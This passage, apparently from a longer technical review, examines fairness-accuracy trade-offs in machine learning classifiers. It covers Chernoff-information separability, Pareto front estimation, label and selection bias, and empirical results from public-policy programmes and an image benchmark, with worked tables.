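Enforcing equal opportunity lowers the disadvantaged group's accuracy by 2.4 points here, although the base rates are equal. Dutta and colleagues use Chernoff information to measure how separable the labels are in each group. It approximates how fast the best achievable error shrinks. They prove that the most accurate classifiers meet their version of equal opportunity if and only if this measure is the same for both groups.

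Collecting more information can reduce the accuracy lost to fairness. Suppose the disadvantaged group takes a second test, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. The group's lowest possible error falls from 6.7% to 5.7%, and its error under equal opportunity falls from 9.1% to 7.3%. Dutta and colleagues prove that a new feature improves separability exactly when it adds information about the label that the existing features lack. A lender whose model misses many good borrowers in one group should therefore look for better data on that group before accepting a loss of accuracy.

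### Data, model class or optimisation

The measured drop in accuracy from training for fairness can be larger than the data make necessary, because the model class is too restricted or because training did not find the best model in the class. To separate these causes from the effect of the data, one needs an estimate of the best Pareto front that any model could achieve on the data.

Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024), in *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, estimate it without training any fair model:

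1. Train a boosted-tree classifier for each group and calibrate it, so that about 30% of the people with a predicted probability of 0.3 are actual positives.
2. Sort each group's probabilities into a histogram.
3. Search for the best way to merge people from the two groups' histograms, subject to a limit on how far the groups may still differ.

The method was designed for fair representations, which are transformed versions of the data that hide group membership. It also provably gives the Pareto front between error and the demographic parity gap for classifiers. When the gap must be zero, the search is a linear program.

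The two histograms look alike on the Law dataset, where the front is flat, and differ on Health and Crime, where it slopes. Equal base rates would not guarantee a flat front. For example, half of the first group could have a probability of 0.9 and half 0.1, while 40% of the second group has a probability of 0.8 and 60% has 0.3. Both base rates are 50%, but the most accurate classifier approves 50% of the first group and 40% of the second.

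Kozdoba and colleagues also report that a boosting method with fairness constraints and a group-threshold method both fall well below their front on Adult, COMPAS and a law school dataset. This gap should be read with some caution, because exact thresholds on the true probabilities would lie on the front. The threshold method's accuracy is measured on test labels, whereas the front's is computed from estimated probabilities. If those probabilities are overconfident, the front is too high. The solver can also stop short of the best solution, which would make the front too low. A safer comparison would apply group thresholds to the same calibrated probabilities and measure the result on test labels.

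Suppose a lender does this at a demographic parity gap of 5 points:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lender's fair network | 80.0% |
| Same network design, retrained with better settings | 81.5% |
| Group thresholds on calibrated boosted trees | 83.5% |
| Boosted trees with no limit on the gap | 85.0% |

The fair network seems to lose five points of accuracy. Retraining recovers 1.5 of them, so at least that much of the loss came from optimisation. Another two points probably come from the model class, including any rule that bars the network from seeing the sensitive attribute. The remaining 1.5 are the best estimate of the loss that the data make unavoidable.

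The Pareto front set by the data itself is convex, so a dent in a measured curve that persists across test splits must come from the model class or the training.

### Biased labels

All of this takes the recorded labels as correct. Suppose instead that the true base rate is 30% in both groups, but the record wrongly marks two thirds of the second group's positives as negative. The recorded rates are then 30% and 10%, as in the first example. Three classifiers illustrate the consequences:

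| Classifier | Parity gap | Error against the record | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the record exactly | 20 points | 0% | 10% |
| Follows the true labels exactly | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Follows the record, then approves people in the second group by lot until the rates match | 0 | 10% | 15.6% |

Parity lowers accuracy by ten points when measured against the recorded labels. When measured against the true labels, the second classifier gains ten points and the third loses almost six. Closing the gap therefore helps only if the features can identify the people whose recorded labels are wrong. Equal opportunity does not guard against these labeling errors, because the classifier that follows the record has a gap of zero on the recorded labels but 67 points on the true labels.

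Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea on data where they controlled the bias. Some of the data was fully simulated. For the rest, they used COMPAS, treating its labels as correct and then corrupting them at varying rates. Rearrest rates differ between the groups in COMPAS, so they also made a version with records removed until the rates matched. They trained ordinary and fairness-aware classifiers on the corrupted labels and scored them on both the corrupted and the correct labels, averaging over ten datasets or splits.

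The fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate on the corrupted labels, which is the usual trade-off. On the clean labels, they were more accurate than the ordinary classifier, and their advantage grew as corruption increased. This result depended on the groups being truly equal. On the COMPAS version with unequal groups, fairness lowered accuracy until the corruption was severe, then raised it.

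Wick and colleagues also tested selection bias, where the training sample contains too few positives from one group. Two fairness methods that relied on the training sample overcorrected and favoured that group. A method that measured the gap between groups on unlabelled data from the whole population stayed close to parity. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper, *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), said that assuming such unlabelled data are fair was a critical limitation. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined these experiments and found that reweighting the training data corrects selection bias but not label bias, so a developer has to know which kind is present.

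Label bias alone can create a large fairness gap. In *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025), raising the injected label bias on UTKFace from 0.2 to 0.4 widened an ordinary network's demographic parity gap from 6 to 25 points. Four other training methods had gaps of 22 to 25 points when the label bias was 0.4.

Researchers often cite Dutta and colleagues for the same argument, but their construction assumes correct labels and puts the bias in the features. In the exam example, if unqualified people in the disadvantaged group also averaged 0, a threshold of 2.0 would be both fair and most accurate. Dutta and colleagues prove that such "ideal" distributions exist whenever one group's labels are less separable. These distributions exist whether or not anything distorted the real ones, so the theorem is weak evidence about any particular dataset. They also acknowledge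 that the ideal distributions are not unique.

The label-bias argument is hard to apply in practice because clean labels are rarely available, which is why Wick and colleagues had to simulate them. The second and third classifiers in the table have the same gap and the same recorded error, so we cannot tell from the dataset which is better. We also cannot rule out that the true base rates are 30% and 10%, in which case parity reduces accuracy by the full amount measured on the recorded labels.

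The lender can sometimes partly check which model is more accurate by investigating the true outcomes in a random sample of the cases where the fair and ordinary models disagree. If the fair model is right in more than half of them, it is the more accurate one, even if it scores lower on the recorded labels. This works for hiring or medical labels that an expert can review, but not for offences that the police never discovered. Without such a check, people who claim that fairness does not reduce accuracy because the labels are biased and people who treat the measured loss of accuracy as real are both relying on assumptions about the true outcomes.

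### Small costs in practice

The best evidence for small costs on real records comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four programmes that can help only a fixed number of cases:

- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of rental housing in San José, California
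- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 school projects at risk of missing their crowdfunding goals

They measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that really had the outcome. Their fairness criterion was the ratio of the groups' true positive rates, which corresponds to equal opportunity. They chose a separate threshold for each group using one period's data and tested the thresholds on the next period's. Before this adjustment, one group's true positive rate was between 50% and 250% higher than the other's. Afterwards the rates were much closer, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

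None of the changes in precision was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.47 to 0.84. A high p-value does not rule out a loss, so the one-point limit is more useful. In the mental health programme, one point is five people out of 500.

The limited number of places probably helps explain the result. If the programme replaces 50 of its 500 people with others whose risk is 5 percentage points lower, it would lose 2.5 correct selections on average, or half a percentage point of precision. Ratios can also make a gap look large when a programme reaches few of the people in need. For example, true positive rates of 15% and 10% have a ratio of 1.5 but differ by only 5 percentage points.

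Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) suggest in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* that how much accuracy fairness seems to sacrifice also depends on how well researchers tune the ordinary model. They compared an ordinary network with 13 alternatives on seven image datasets, tuning every method separately on each dataset and using over 10,000 GPU hours. Most of the specialised fairness methods did not significantly outperform the tuned ordinary network when judged on both fairness and accuracy. The optimiser, its learning rate and the pretrained weights mattered most in tuning, while batch size and network depth mattered less.

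RandAugment, which applies random transformations to the training images, did better. It raised accuracy (or AUC, on the two medical datasets) on all seven datasets, and the demographic parity score on five. The parity gains were often tiny, such as from 67.2 to 67.4 out of 100 on CelebA. The difference in accuracy between groups narrowed on only two datasets. RandAugment mostly made the model better for both groups, which is useful, but Tan and colleagues overstate the parity gains by calling them consistent.

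Several methods also improved accuracy and fairness together on Waterbirds, where the "groups" are land and water backgrounds. The training images mostly show each kind of bird on its usual background, while the test images show each kind equally often on both. A model that ignores the background therefore does better on both objectives. Tan and colleagues warn that such datasets make fairness look easier to achieve than it is for social groups.

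### How far this conflicts with the steep curves

The results appear to conflict mostly because they use different fairness criteria. Rodolfa and colleagues equalised true positive rates, which need not reduce accuracy even when base rates differ. The steepest part of the trade-off on the ACS tasks was for demographic parity, where a difference in base rates sets a minimum error. Rodolfa and colleagues' result therefore does not show that a programme could equalise selection rates with as little loss of accuracy.

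The benchmark results depend on the starting model. If augmentation improves both accuracy and fairness, the original network was not on the Pareto front, so the improvement doesn't show how much accuracy is lost as fairness increases along the front. The same reasoning applies when a fairness method appears to lose no accuracy compared with a badly tuned baseline.

The benchmark also covers mainly the accurate end of the front. Tan and colleagues selected models that kept both groups' accuracy at least as high as the ordinary network's where they could, and among these chose the smallest difference in accuracy. This rule tends to pass over models that give up accuracy for a smaller demographic parity gap. Even so, their results for predicting wavy hair on CelebA contain a familiar curve:

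| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity score | Accuracy lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.6% | 67.2 | |
| GapReg, a penalty on the gap | 85.6% | 75.9 | 0.11 |
| MCDP, another penalty method | 80.3% | 93.1 | 0.31 |

The second step loses almost three times as much accuracy per point of fairness gained as the first, which is consistent with a convex front. MCDP raised the parity score on all seven datasets but lowered accuracy or AUC on four. Specialised methods can therefore still reduce the gap, even though they rarely beat a tuned network.

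The results still conflict on equal opportunity. Rodolfa and colleagues nearly closed large gaps while losing at most one point of precision, but FairTFM lost about one point of accuracy for every point removed from the equal opportunity gap on the ACS tasks. Some of the difference may arise because Rodolfa and colleagues measured precision among a fixed number of selected cases, while FairTFM was measured on accuracy over everyone. A larger cause is probably FairTFM's adversarial training, which is stricter than equal opportunity requires. The missing comparison with group thresholds on an ordinary foundation model would show how much of FairTFM's accuracy loss comes from the data.
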